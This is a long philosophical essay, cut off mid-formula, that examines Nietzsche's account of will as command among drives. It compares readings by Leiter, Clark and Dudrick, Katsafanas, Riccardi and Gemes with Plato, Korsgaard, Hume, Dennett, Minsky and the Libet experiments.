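The wording supports Leiter, because Nietzsche finds the feeling of command in *every* will. Clark and Dudrick could answer that reaching for tea isn't an act of will, so "every will" still covers only a small class of actions. Nietzsche's point that people mostly give orders they expect to succeed is harder for them to answer. It fits standing up or raising an arm much better than giving up cigarettes, where orders often fail. If section 19 were about temptation, people would lack the long record of obedience that Nietzsche thinks misleads them.

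The two sides also disagree about a pronoun. The commander's thought in German is "ich bin frei, 'er' muss gehorchen". Clark and Dudrick translate *er* as "he", arguing that the passage contains no masculine noun for it to replace. "He" suggests a subordinate who can understand an order. Leiter prefers "it", as does Judith Norman in her translation. German uses *er* for any masculine noun, and Leiter thinks *er* obviously refers here to the body, *der Körper*. When a reader of his blog listed translators who had chosen "he", Leiter allowed that this translation wasn't wrong.

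In both the 1885 draft and the printed text, Nietzsche mentions a feeling of superiority over "the one who must obey" just before he writes *er*. The pronoun naturally refers back to that phrase, so "he" is probably the better translation. But it doesn't follow that the one who obeys has a mind. Nietzsche wrote a plain *er* in the draft and added quotation marks around it only later, which suggests that he did not want readers to picture an actual subordinate.

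### The homunculus fallacy

"Homunculus" is Latin for "little man". Philosophers use it for a human-like part that a theory puts inside a person to explain what the person does. Riccardi distinguishes two ways such a theory can go wrong.

A theorist may attribute to a part something that only a whole person or animal can have. When someone burns a hand, the person is in pain, and it makes no sense to say that a region of their brain is. Philosophers sometimes call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. A theorist may also explain an ability by introducing a part that already has it. If we explain how people see by supposing that a small viewer inside the head watches a screen, we still have to explain how the viewer sees.

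Nietzsche knew this explanatory version well. In section 11 he mocks Kant for asking how we can make a certain kind of judgement and answering, in effect, that we have a faculty for making it. He compares Kant to the doctor in Molière's comedy who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Some readers think Nietzsche then made the same mistake. Peter Poellner points out that Nietzsche always describes how drives work in mental vocabulary, and concludes that Nietzsche treats them as agents. Riccardi thinks Poellner draws this conclusion too quickly, because a theorist may use mental words for a part of the mind as long as the part doesn't need anything that only whole persons have and doesn't already possess the ability being explained.

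Literal commands are hard to fit within those limits. Wotling's reading explains a person's will by parts that have wills, and if it makes each part conscious, it commits the mereological fallacy too. Clark and Dudrick's reading requires even more of the parts. According to Katsafanas, a party that obeys a command has to perceive another as commanding, understand the order, be moved to comply, and then do what the order requires. A party that recognises *authority* must also be able to tell a rightful commander from a bully. These are sophisticated abilities to attribute to something like a drive for warmth, and they are very close to the self-command that the drives were supposed to explain.

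### Chimpanzees and drives

Clark and Dudrick reply that an explanation of this kind is circular only if the parts are as complex as the whole. They want to explain full human agency, and they think commanding, obeying and recognising authority are simpler than that. They appeal to Daniel Dennett, who allows theories to use inner agents as long as each is simpler than the agent it helps to explain.

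Clark and Dudrick compare the drives to a troop of chimpanzees or a pack of wolves. An animal's behaviour in such a group depends on its rank as well as its strength. Scientists describe the group as having a political order without supposing that the animals think of it that way. Clark and Dudrick conclude that drives need not be conscious of their political situation, or conscious at all.

Katsafanas answers that this last step doesn't follow. A chimpanzee that gives way to a superior is certainly conscious of the other animal's menacing posture, even if it has no idea of a political order. Some scientists credit chimpanzees with recognising authority, but nobody credits ants with it, although ant colonies have elaborate hierarchies. This suggests that real obedience takes considerable intelligence. If each of a person's drives had the mental powers of a chimpanzee, he thinks, Nietzsche's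 theory would belong with the wilder biological speculations of the nineteenth century.

The comparison has some historical appeal for Riccardi. Espinas wrote that subordination among apes requires a leader who commands and guides, so Nietzsche may have had such groups in mind. But Espinas also thought rank among apes depended on their ability to convey thoughts by signs, so apes are poor models for something without a mind.

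Riccardi sees a deeper conflict between Sellars and Dennett, on both of whom Clark and Dudrick rely. Followers of Sellars usually reserve the space of reasons for creatures that can respond to reasons as such, an ability they connect with language. This excludes apes, and certainly drives. Dennett allows mental descriptions of a person's parts, but only because simpler and simpler mechanisms can eventually replace them, which would leave no irreducible right to rule. Clark and Dudrick's claims about reasons thus require drives to be cleverer than apes, but their answer to the charge of circularity requires drives to be far simpler.

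Drives could easily have a weaker kind of rank, which would avoid the fallacy. Railway signals can hold back a heavy goods train while a light express passes. The express goes first because of its priority, not its weight. The levers in the signal box aren't conscious and don't recognise the express's right of way. The railway company decided on it, and engineers built the levers to match. Drives ranked in this way would lack the recognised authority that distinguishes Clark and Dudrick's reading from others.

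Katsafanas also objects on textual grounds. If every drive is a little agent, he argues, Nietzsche has only discovered that there are more selves than people supposed, without changing the idea of a self. Clark and Dudrick themselves explain the "atomistic need" that Nietzsche attacks in section 12 as a wish for small units that resemble familiar large things, and the drives they describe look very much like such units. In support, Katsafanas quotes an 1885 note in which Nietzsche refuses to "babble" about unity, soul and person.

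This is a good objection to Clark and Dudrick, but the note is weak evidence for it, because in the same note Nietzsche also describes the alliance of living beings with wills of their own. The note shows that he wanted to get rid of the indivisible soul, but it doesn't show that he thought its replacements were mindless.

Katsafanas himself proposes that a drive evaluates and interprets only as part of a whole organism. For example, it is the hungry person who evaluates a sandwich, not the hunger by itself. This avoids the mereological fallacy because it attributes the evaluating to the person. Riccardi doubts that it removes the whole problem, because any theory that divides the mind has to say what the parts do. He cites Geert Keil's finding that the problem also affects Plato, Aristotle, Kant and Freud.

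### From strength to causes

Clark and Dudrick argue that the order of the drives must be normative. As Katsafanas reconstructs the argument from their book, they start from the claim that differences in strength can't explain how drives are related. They infer that causes can't explain it, and then that only norms can.

Katsafanas rejects the first inference, using a university as his example. Ranking the president, dean and faculty from strongest to weakest explains almost nothing about how a university works, but its workings can still have a causal explanation. A better one would mention who controls the budget, who appoints whom and what people are used to doing. Similarly, a drive for knowledge might dominate a person by redirecting their other drives and shaping how they deliberate and see their surroundings.

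The inference looks better than it is because "strength" is ambiguous. Suppose the smoker has an intense craving but leaves the packet in the drawer. If "strength" means felt intensity, the weaker motive won, but causes such as a habit or the memory of a parent's illness could explain why. If "strength" means whatever prevails, the resolution was stronger by definition, so there is no victory of a weaker motive to explain. The case does not show, in either sense, that anything other than causes settled the outcome.

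Clark and Dudrick themselves write, in a passage that Mollison quotes, that a ruling class is stronger partly because others recognise its authority. Soldiers who accept a president's right to command will carry out the president's orders, and soldiers who stop accepting it may not. Recognition therefore has causal effects, which suggests that political order is both normative and causal. But Mollison points out that Clark and Dudrick insist elsewhere on an order of the drives that is normative *instead of* causal, which is harder to believe than an order that is both.

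Mollison thinks that a purely causal account does leave something out, even if the argument for that conclusion is bad. Recovering alcoholics may feel strongly drawn to drink without valuing drinking, and we could list every cause of their feelings without saying what they ought to do. Katsafanas doubts that Nietzsche would have separated causal from evaluative descriptions so cleanly, since Nietzsche suspected that supposedly neutral accounts of causes already contain evaluations.

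Mollison's solution, taken from Leibniz, is to treat causes and aims as two ways of describing the same drives. A drive is one cause among others when seen from outside, but from the person's own point of view it is a striving for something, and its aim sets a standard of success. An amoeba that adjusts its movements in search of food meets such a standard without judging anything about rights. This account avoids the homunculus, but it provides a weaker norm than Clark and Dudrick want. A craving for nicotine succeeds by its own standard when the smoker lights up, but that success doesn't give the craving any authority.

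### Plato's city

The comparison between a person and a state is more than two thousand years older than *Beyond Good and Evil*. In Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates divides an ideal city into rulers, the soldiers who assist them, and producers. He finds three corresponding parts in the soul: reason, spirit (the source of anger and pride) and appetite. His argument for separate parts also starts from temptation. Thirsty people sometimes refuse to drink. Socrates holds that nothing can do opposite things in the same respect, towards the same object, at the same time, so he concludes that one part of them wants the drink and another forbids it.

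Recognised authority is central to Plato's account. He thinks a city or a soul is temperate when its ruling and subordinate parts agree about which should rule, and that reason deserves to rule because it is wise and takes care of the whole soul. Clark and Dudrick's account of the drives is similar, but Nietzsche doesn't justify any drive's rule in this way. In section 6 he says that every drive claims to be the legitimate master, but he never says that any of them is right.

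The homunculus problem is unusually vivid in Plato's Republic. In Book IX, Socrates compares the soul to a many-headed beast, a lion and a human being, joined inside a figure that looks human from the outside. The inner human being represents reason, so the image explains how people govern themselves by placing a smaller person inside them who does the governing.

### Korsgaard's constitution

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard draws on Plato and Kant to keep the political model without treating the ruler as the real person. In *Self-Constitution* (2009) she rejects what she calls the Combat Model, on which reason and passion fight for control and the winner determines what happens. On that model it's hard to see what role the person plays. If the person is only the place where the fight happens, the action isn't really theirs, and if the person is one of the fighters, we need to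 know why they are that one and not the other.

On Korsgaard's Constitution Model, appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision. Agents identify with their constitution, the arrangement that gives each part its role. Under this constitution reason should rule, but reason is only one part of the agent, who is the whole that the constitution organises. In the same way, a prime minister who signs a treaty commits the country if its constitution gives the office that power, but the same person's signature would not commit the country a year after they lost an election.

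Korsgaard's model avoids the homunculus fallacy when the question is what makes a movement count as the action of a whole person, which is her main concern. "Reason decides" can then simply mean that the person decides by reasoning, and no part needs a mind of its own. The model also isn't circular, because it isn't meant to explain where the ability to decide comes from. But if someone treats the three roles as mechanisms inside the person, reason has to understand what appetite proposes and spirit has to understand what reason has decided, so both versions of the fallacy return. Clark and Dudrick can't use Korsgaard's defense, because they want the drives to explain human agency.

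Korsgaard's model also gives a different account of the mistake that Nietzsche's governing class makes. A minister who claims to have built a bridge credits one office with the whole country's work, but he would be right to say "we built it" if he were speaking for the country. Similarly, "I got up" is true of the whole person, including the legs, and the mistake would be to add that the will did it alone. On Korsgaard's model, an action belongs to the whole person whether or not they enjoy its success, and a failure belongs to the whole person too.

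Plato had already described identification with losses as well as gains. In Book V of the *Republic*, Socrates says that when someone hurts a finger, the whole community of body and soul feels it, and we say that the *person* has a pain in the finger. He thinks the best city is similar, because its citizens say "mine" about the same gains and losses. Nietzsche's commander, by contrast, shares only the executor's pleasures.

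Nietzsche could agree with Korsgaard that people act as wholes only when their parts are in some kind of order, since he too writes of a *well-built* commonwealth. He would be less likely to agree that reason has a right to rule. In his notes, the ruling parts depend on their subjects, and the limits of their power keep shifting. Such a constitution would describe which parts currently prevail in a person, but it would not give any of them the right to prevail.

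## The view that ruling means controlling the mind's resources

One part of a person can prevail over another without any right to do so, and without the other part knowing. Ken Gemes (2009) suggests in *Freud and Nietzsche on sublimation* that a drive rules in this way when it gets the use of resources that other drives also need. These resources are limited, since a person has one pair of eyes and one pair of legs, and can attend to very little at a time.

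Gemes imagines someone who sees a moderately large animal nearby. If the drive for nourishment is stronger, the person sees a possible meal, and their eyes search for the quickest way to reach it. If the drive for survival is stronger, their eyes search for the quickest escape. A hungry person runs away because fear has taken over their eyes and legs, so that hunger can't direct them, not because hunger recognises fear as its superior and stands aside.

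The same description fits the person in the cold bedroom. While the drive for warmth dominates, they notice the draught from the window and remember that nobody expects them before ten. A minute later they are thinking about an unfinished letter, and the blankets begin to feel stuffy. Different drives have in turn controlled what they noticed, remembered and felt, without any part of them telling another what to do.

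### Hume's definition of a master

Riccardi builds on Gemes's suggestion, but he needs a reason to call this ruling rather than just winning. He finds one in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where the Scottish philosopher David Hume defines a master as someone whose situation, created by force or agreement, gives him "a power of directing in certain particulars the actions of another". The definition comes from Hume's discussion of cause and effect, where he says that one thing can be causally related to another by having the power to move it, even when it isn't using that power. He counts government and subordination as relations of this kind.

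Hume defines a master by what the master can do, regardless of what the servant thinks about it, so one drive can be the master of another even if neither can recognise anything. Rank also does not depend on success at a given moment, since a master who is asleep is still a master. Fowles (2022), in a review of Riccardi's book *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, describes the order of the drives on this account as dispositional, meaning that it concerns what the drives have the power to bring about, whatever is happening at the moment. For example, a walker who runs from a bull is not ruled by fear if fear seldom governs what they do on other days.

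Hume also compared the soul to a commonwealth held together by government and subordination. Georg Schneider, a psychologist who influenced Nietzsche, wrote in 1882 that the strongest drive gains "dominance" over the others and necessarily leads to action. Schneider was describing causes, and Riccardi thinks Nietzsche used such words in the same way. A psychologist of the 1880s could therefore write about dominance without believing in little rulers inside the mind. This doesn't prove that Nietzsche never believed in them, and his notebooks suggest that he did for a while.

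### Ruling through feelings

Riccardi adds feelings to the eyes and legs of Gemes's example. He thinks each drive disposes a person to various feelings, depending on the situation. In an interview with Richard Marshall for *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, he gives the example of the drive to care for one's children. It makes parents worry when their children are in trouble, feel relief when the trouble passes, and get angry when someone treats the children unfairly. A high-ranking drive shapes a person's feelings about much of life, including their other drives. An ascetic who feels ashamed of sexual desire is less likely to act on it, so the shame keeps the sexual drive subordinate.

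Nietzsche describes this process in his discussion of the criminal in *Twilight of the Idols*. The criminal is a strong person whose aggressive instincts would have served him well in wilder and more dangerous surroundings. In society, they bring him suspicion, danger and disgrace. His liveliest drives soon "fuse with depressive affects", so the urge to do what he does best also brings on fear. After years of this, his feelings turn against his instincts, which he experiences as a fate that has befallen him.

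Riccardi reads the affect of command the same way. In section 268 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche writes that the rank order of a soul's values depends on which group of sensations is the first to wake up, speak and give commands. Riccardi concludes that a higher drive controls a lower one by causing a commanding thought and, above all, a feeling of command aimed at the lower drive.

The commanding thought is a harder case, because Riccardi also defends a limited epiphenomenalism. He holds that "reflectively conscious" states, the ones people put into words, are never among the mental causes of a particular action. On this view the thought "I want to get up", if it comes in words, may have other effects but doesn't help to get the person out of bed, though the feeling of command still could. Fowles accepts that Nietzsche thought conscious volitions were not enough for action, but he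 is less persuaded that Nietzsche denied them even an indirect contribution.

### The intellect as an instrument

In section 109 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche lists ways to weaken a violent drive. For example, people can avoid the occasions that set it off, or link its satisfaction to a painful thought until satisfying it becomes painful to think about. Nietzsche denies that we choose between these methods, though they look like techniques of self-command. He calls the intellect the blind instrument of a rival drive.

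Leiter took this to mean that the intellect is a spectator, but on Gemes's account it is a resource, like the eyes. Any drive might use the abilities to plan, remember and picture consequences, and a drive that gains the use of them has a better chance of prevailing. A comparison in Tom Stern's *Against Nietzsche's 'Theory' of the Drives* supports this reading. If the mafia rigs a trial to free its boss, Stern writes, the verdict must affect whether the boss goes free, since there would otherwise be no reason to rig it.

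Riccardi's most extreme case is the fanatic. In section 347 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche calls fanaticism a kind of hypnosis of the whole system of the senses and the intellect that overfeeds a single point of view and a single feeling. Riccardi interprets this as an allocation of resources in which one drive gets everything.

The rest of that section makes the fanatic an awkward example. Nietzsche writes there that the will, as the affect of command, is the decisive sign of sovereignty and strength. He thinks fanatics lack will and want somebody else to command them, and he calls fanaticism the only "strength of will" that weak and insecure people can achieve. So for Nietzsche, a person in whom one drive controls everything can't command.

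Gemes's main subject, sublimation, may supply what is missing. In sublimation, a drive gives up its original aim for another that suits the master drive, as when a quarrelsome person becomes a trial lawyer. *Nietzsche on the necessity of repression* argues that Nietzsche recommends sublimating the impulses a person can use and eliminating those they can't. A master drive that puts the others to work is like a governing class that relies on engineers and labourers. The fanatic's master drive has instead weakened the drives that could have served it.

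### The self behind the "I"

Nietzsche published the first part of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* in 1883, three years before *Beyond Good and Evil*. In the speech "On the Despisers of the Body", the prophet Zarathustra tells people who are proud of the word "I" that their body is something greater, which doesn't say "I" but does it. The body is a "great reason", many things with one direction, both a herd and its shepherd. The senses and the mind are its tools and toys. Behind them stands the self, a mighty ruler who lives in the body and *is* the body. The self tells the "I" to feel pain, and the "I" then suffers and thinks about how to stop suffering, which is what its thinking is meant for.

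Gemes thinks a sub-agent rules by controlling what a person thinks about, much as a pain in the foot can. The pain fills their attention, and they start wondering whether there is a stone in their shoe. They do the thinking themselves, but they didn't choose the topic. This kind of control involves no orders, so the ruling sub-agent doesn't have to be a homunculus, a person within the person, as it would if "ruler" were taken literally.

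The speech also reverses the roles of section 19, where people use "I" for the part that commands. For Zarathustra, the "I" obeys. Riccardi offers a way to reconcile the two when he says, in his interview with Marshall, that the perspective we identify with is only that of the dominant drive or drives, not a higher viewpoint above them. The "I" might then serve the ruling drives while speaking in their name, as an ambassador says "we insist" on behalf of a government. This doesn't fully fit *Zarathustra*, where the self is the whole body, herd and shepherd together, and not just the dominant drives.

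### What a conscious choice can add

Katsafanas (2014), in *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will*, argues that conscious choice still has some role even if whichever drive is strongest directs our thinking. He starts from three claims that followers of Kant make about people who stop to think before acting: reflecting on a motive suspends its influence, motives incline people towards a choice without settling it, and the choice normally settles what they do. On his reading, Nietzsche rejects the first claim and accepts modest versions of the other two.

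Katsafanas explains why suspension fails with the example of a jealous man who asks himself whether his jealousy is reasonable. The man recalls that his partner came home a little late and ended a phone call quickly. These facts would mean nothing to anyone else, but they strike him as evidence because he is jealous, so he concludes that his jealousy is reasonable. Katsafanas points out that Othello also deliberates at length, and that his jealousy distorts the deliberation. People can step back from a motive and examine it while it still influences what they find.

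Reflection can still change how a person sees things. Katsafanas (2013), in a chapter also called *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, borrows an example from the philosopher Iris Murdoch. A mother thinks her son has married a silly, vulgar girl. She then suspects that she is being snobbish and jealous, tells herself to look again, and gradually comes to see the same behaviour as spontaneous and delightfully youthful, though her daughter-in-law hasn't changed. If *Daybreak* is right, some other drive must have prompted the second look, but the second look could still have changed her view.

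Katsafanas contrasts two models of choice. On the "triggering" model, which he attributes to the Kantians, desires can only incline a person toward an action, and the person doesn't act until the will consents. This seems to fit someone who wants ice cream, thinks about the calories and doesn't eat it. On the "vector" model, a decision adds one more motive to the existing ones, and the action results from all of them together, just as several forces pulling on an object determine where it goes. This fits an alcoholic who decides not to have another drink, holds out for a while, and then drinks.

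Motives don't come in units, but invented numbers make the vector model easier to follow. Suppose the wish to stay in bed has a strength of 10, the wish to get up has a strength of 9, and deciding to get up adds 2 to the wish to get up. The person gets up because 11 is more than 10, and would have stayed in bed without the decision. On a colder morning, when the wish to stay in bed has a strength of 15, the same decision fails. A strong will, in the sense of section 21, would be one whose decisions add a lot.

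Decisions can also change the other motives, though slowly. Katsafanas imagines two people who feel the same pity for someone in distress. One comes to see the feeling as a good reason to help, and the other as a nuisance to get rid of. Nietzsche tried to reinterpret his own pity in the second way, with mixed success. In a letter of August 1880, he admitted that his whole philosophy "totters" after an hour's sympathetic conversation with strangers.

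Katsafanas's claim that people with the same motives could choose differently is harder to accept because he also thinks Nietzsche was a determinist. Both can be true only if something besides motives affects the choice, such as the order in which considerations happen to come to mind. Strong wills also have a simpler explanation. The reviewer of Katsafanas's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Nietzsche writes about *breeding* an animal that can make promises. Good training might make people better at keeping their commitments without giving them any special power of reflection.

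On the vector model, the commander has about as much power as a minister with one vote in a cabinet. That vote sometimes decides the matter, and over the years the minister may change how colleagues vote. The commander therefore has real influence, but it would be an exaggeration to say that it rules the mind.

### Minds with no one in charge

A minister with only one vote is still a person, so a theory that compares parts of the mind to ministers must also explain how those parts work. Riccardi defends his use of words like "rule" with a method Dennett described in *Brainstorms* (1978). A theorist divides a difficult task among several imaginary clerks, each less clever than someone who could do the whole task. The theorist then divides each clerk's job among still duller clerks, and continues until the clerks only add and subtract and a machine can replace them. This avoids the homunculus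 fallacy as long as the jobs get simpler at every step.

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, tried to describe a whole mind in this way in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He called its parts "agents", and each does something so simple that it needs no mind. When a child builds a tower of blocks, for example, an agent called Builder switches on others called Begin, Add and End, and Add in turn switches on Find, Get and Put. Builder, the commander here, only turns other agents on and off, although it and all the agents under it together seem to know how to build towers. That knowledge lies in how the agents are connected.

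Minsky also explained how such a mind could settle conflicts without a judge. The child likes knocking towers down as well as building them, so Builder has a rival called Wrecker, and both work under a higher agent for playing with blocks. Minsky proposed that the longer two agents obstruct each other, the weaker the agent above them becomes against its own rivals. A child who can't choose between building and wrecking may therefore go and eat, even though no agent has decided that it is time for lunch.

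Another of Minsky's examples resembles what Riccardi says about ruling through feelings. Someone working on a problem gets bored and sleepy, then imagines that a competitor, Professor Challenger, is about to solve it. The anger keeps them awake and working, even though Challenger had never been interested in problems of that sort. According to Minsky, the agent for work used anger to hold off sleep because it couldn't switch sleep off directly. If he is right, people resort to such tricks because no part of them can simply give the order.

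A mind like this would still say "I", and Dennett explained why in "The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity" (1992). A hoop's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in the middle, but it is still useful for working out when the hoop will tip over. Dennett thought the self was a similar abstraction, around which people organise the story of what they do.

Dennett imagined a machine that writes novels and prints out a story beginning "Call me Gilbert". He then imagined the machine on wheels, with a camera, writing a story that follows whatever happens to it. If someone hits the machine with a bat, it writes that somebody hit Gilbert. The reports about Gilbert are now useful and largely true, although nothing inside the machine corresponds to him.

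On this account, "I got up" can be a good summary of what a whole person did, even if it describes their inner workings badly. Dennett also explains more easily than Riccardi Nietzsche's remark that people identify with the executor, because the main character in a story about the whole body already includes the legs, whereas it is unclear why an "I" that stands for the dominant drive should include them. The usual objection is that a story about a self needs somebody to believe it. Dennett has to reply that believing it is another job that many simple parts do together.

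### Command without disobedience

A soldier can understand an order and refuse it, but it is hard to find anything like refusal in Gemes's example. If the drive for survival gets the use of the legs, the person runs, and if it doesn't, it hasn't ruled on this occasion. Control also doesn't require obedience, since a thief can have complete control over a stolen car without the car obeying him.

Hume's definition helps a little, because it allows a ruling drive to fail now and then without losing its rank, just as a servant who ignores one instruction is still a servant if the master can usually direct him. But a failed order differs from a failed push because the order specifies what should have happened. Riccardi can account for this difference if he keeps the commanding thought, since a thought such as "Get up" describes an act that may or may not follow. His account still leaves no room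 for refusal, because a part has to understand an order to refuse it.

Agreement, the other source of power in Hume's definition, is a problem for Riccardi too. Servants who agreed to serve recognise their master. Riccardi can't say that drives recognise one, so he can only compare them to servants whom a master holds by force.

Control of the mind's resources may be enough to account for section 19. Nietzsche attributes constraint, pressure and resistance to the obeying party, and resistance requires only that something pulls the other way. But anyone who thinks, as Clark and Dudrick do, that the parts must also accept the commander's authority will conclude that Gemes and Riccardi are explaining something other than ruling.

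### A winner that feels alien

An alcoholic who decides not to drink, and then drinks, raises a different difficulty. The craving controlled their attention and actions, so it prevailed by Gemes's test. But they may say afterwards that something came over them, and identify with the decision they didn't carry out. Someone who gets out of a warm bed doesn't usually say that the drive to get up came over them. A drive prevailed in both cases, so prevailing can't by itself explain why people call one drive "me" and experience another as an intruder.

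Riccardi's account of the criminal suggests that a drive comes to feel foreign when it regularly brings painful feelings. The alcoholic's craving feels foreign even when it leads them to drink, because the drives that govern most of their life, such as those concerned with work and family, make them ashamed of it. Katsafanas has a similar condition for valuing something. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks a person values whatever a drive makes attractive to them, provided that they don't disapprove of being attracted to it. The reviewer notes that this disapproval can come from another drive.

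Painful feelings about a motive don't reliably show that it is foreign to the self. People who laughed at a friend's misfortune may be ashamed precisely because the laughter was theirs. Long addiction is also difficult for Riccardi, since a craving may control someone's attention, memory and plans for twenty years without their ever accepting it as part of who they are. He could reply that the craving never controlled how they felt about it. This is a good reply, but it makes one resource, a person's attitude to their own motives, count for more than all the others. Gemes's account doesn't explain why that attitude should matter more than control over bodily movement. Dennett's might, because whatever controls how people describe themselves also determines who their story is about.

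### Whether Nietzsche had a theory of drives

Stern thinks Nietzsche had no view about drives that someone could state, though all these interpreters assume he did. The things Nietzsche calls drives include anger, stubbornness, thievery, doubting, and a taste for "gentle sunlight and little talking". He treats revenge as a drive in one place, an affect in another, and the result of an affect in a third. Gemes, Riccardi and Katsafanas use hunger as their stock example, but Stern finds it only once among the drives in Nietzsche's published works, in a passage where Nietzsche calls it untypical.

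Stern finds at least four incompatible accounts of how drives relate to conscious deliberation. In section 129 of *Daybreak*, deliberation is one strong motive among others that we can't see and that sometimes override it. Elsewhere the drives manipulate it. In *Twilight of the Idols* it causes nothing, and in *Beyond Good and Evil* thinking is just a relation between drives. Nietzsche's changing his mind can't explain these conflicts, because most of the positions recur from the early 1880s to 1888. *Daybreak* by itself contains both the claim that our intellect is the blind tool of a drive and, in section 560, the advice to tend our drives as a gardener tends plants. Stern objects that such a gardener would himself be made of drives and be a tool of the drives he tends.

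Two of Stern's objections also threaten the idea that drives compete for resources, regardless of who held it. Katsafanas writes that drives make things "salient", or noticeable. Stern replies that making something salient can be a deliberate act, like putting a phrase in italics, which requires having read the phrase. Fear can hardly turn someone's eyes towards the exits until something in them has registered a danger. Stern also points out that Nietzsche confidently explained famous people by their drives, even though he thought drives were largely unknowable. If we can tell which drive was stronger only from what the person did, then "the drive for survival was stronger" adds nothing to "they ran away", just as saying that opium has a sleep-inducing power doesn't explain why it puts people to sleep.

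Dennett's method offers a reply to the objection about salience. A smoke alarm responds to smoke without knowing anything about fires, and many detectors of that kind could direct a person's eyes. This is a plausible account of how people notice large animals, but it is less plausible for a dream that Nietzsche describes in *Twilight of the Idols*. As Stern reads the passage, a drive keeps the sound of a cannon shot out of the sleeper's awareness until the drive has made up a story to explain the noise.

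Katsafanas argues that Nietzsche's account is coherent if we understand drives as dispositions that influence what people perceive, feel and think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche* article is more cautious, and credits later scholars with deepening and clarifying a theory that Nietzsche scattered across many writings. This concedes much to Stern, since a theory that needs so much clarifying belongs partly to the people who clarified it. But people's lasting dispositions may well compete for their attention even if Nietzsche contradicted himself about this.

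Riccardi's definition of rank also helps answer the charge of emptiness, because it lets us look for a dominant drive before the act it is supposed to explain. In section 119 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche imagines that someone in the marketplace laughs at us as we pass. One person gets angry, another worries, another starts thinking about the nature of laughter, and another is pleased. If the person who got angry also takes a distracted cashier as a personal insult and a driver who pulls in front as an attack, we have reason to say that an aggressive drive ranks high in them and to predict how they will take the next ambiguous remark. Because that prediction could be wrong, the explanation is more informative than the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

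## Does the feeling of having willed track what caused the act?

A person who says "I got up because I decided to" is making a claim about causes. In *Nietzsche's Theory of the Will*, Leiter uses experiments by Libet and Wegner to argue that the feeling of having willed an act is a poor guide to what caused it. Later researchers have challenged the conclusions Libet and Wegner drew.

If Leiter is right, the person would have got up even without the feeling of command, as long as everything else that prepared the act had stayed the same. If the command is a secondary cause, as Russell and Katsafanas think, removing it would sometimes change what the person does. Riccardi would expect the felt command to matter, but not the thought in words. All of them expect people to feel in command before most of their successful acts, so counting successes can't decide between them, as the example of the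 hundred mornings showed. Deciding between them would take evidence that separates the feeling from the preparation of the act.

The feeling could also be only partly accurate. Someone who feels that they moved a cursor may be right that their own hand moved it but wrong that a conscious decision moved the hand. So experiments on whether people can tell their own movements from other people's don't show whether conscious decisions have effects.

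### Libet's clock

Electrodes on the scalp pick up a slow electrical shift, the readiness potential, that can begin a second or more before a voluntary movement. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* whether the conscious wish to move begins as early.

The participants watched a spot of light that circled a dial every 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, they bent the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active. In other trials, the participants reported when they felt a faint pulse to the skin, which showed how far off each person's clock readings were. The experimenters averaged the brain recordings over series of 40 movements.

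The main results came from five students. When they moved spontaneously, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement and the wish about 200 milliseconds before it, a gap of roughly 350 milliseconds. In series where they had planned some of the movements, the gap was about 800 milliseconds. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision.

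Three of the five students also said that a few of their movements had surprised them, because they remembered no wish to move beforehand. These movements are like the person getting up on some mornings without a command, and they suggest that such a small movement doesn't always require a conscious wish.

The order of events fits Leiter's view that something unconscious prepares the act and also produces the feeling. It also fits the rival view, because a wish with an unconscious cause can still cause a movement. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (Shepherd, 2015) reports the philosopher Alfred Mele's argument that 200 milliseconds is long enough for an intention to form and set off the movement.

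*The performance of mind* (2026) objects to the usual interpretation because the participants had also consciously agreed to flex their wrists, leaving only the timing open. Schopenhauer would have called this agreement mere deliberation, but the participants would not have flexed their wrists without it.

### How firm the timings are

*A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined 43 studies with 804 participants and found the same order of events. But only six of the studies had measured the gap that matters most, between brain activity and the wish. That gap averaged 479 milliseconds, and the true gap in another study of this kind was estimated to lie between 116 and 842 milliseconds. Across 33 studies, people dated the wish only 122 milliseconds before the movement, which gives an intention less time to work than Mele allowed for.

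How researchers locate the start of the potential also matters. *Lost in time* (2015) reports a replication in which one method reversed the order for one participant, putting the wish before the potential.

People's reports of when they wished to move are even more fragile. Braun and colleagues describe experiments in which some participants dated their movements first and their wishes later, while others did the reverse. Those who began with movements placed the wish clearly before the movement, as in 1983, while those who began with wishes gave nearly the same time for both. The first group may have learned from the task that a wish ought to come earlier.

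Events after the movement can also shift the reported time of the decision. Mylopoulos (2015), in *Conscious intention*, discusses an experiment in which magnetic pulses stimulated a brain area in front of the motor cortex, either just after people moved or 200 milliseconds later. People dated their decision earlier with the pulses than without them. Mylopoulos argues that being wrong about when one decided is different from being wrong about whether one decided, in reply to those who conclude that conscious decisions are invented after the fact.

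The clock also adds errors. *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) explains that people tend to remember a moving pointer as further along than it was. In early experiments, faster pointers led to later reports. Researchers can check how accurately someone dates a tone because they know when it sounded, but they have no independent record of when a wish occurred. Correcting the reported time of a wish by the error for a skin pulse therefore assumes that people date both in the same way.

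### Looking back from the movement

Suppose someone records the level of a river for years, picks out every flood, and averages the levels in the weeks before each one. The average climbs smoothly towards the flood, even if the river was only rising and falling with the weather. The average leaves out the many times the river rose nearly as high and then fell back.

The readiness potential may arise in the same way, according to Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. In models of this type, the level of activity *x* in the motor system changes during each short interval Δ*t* by

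(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + random noise.

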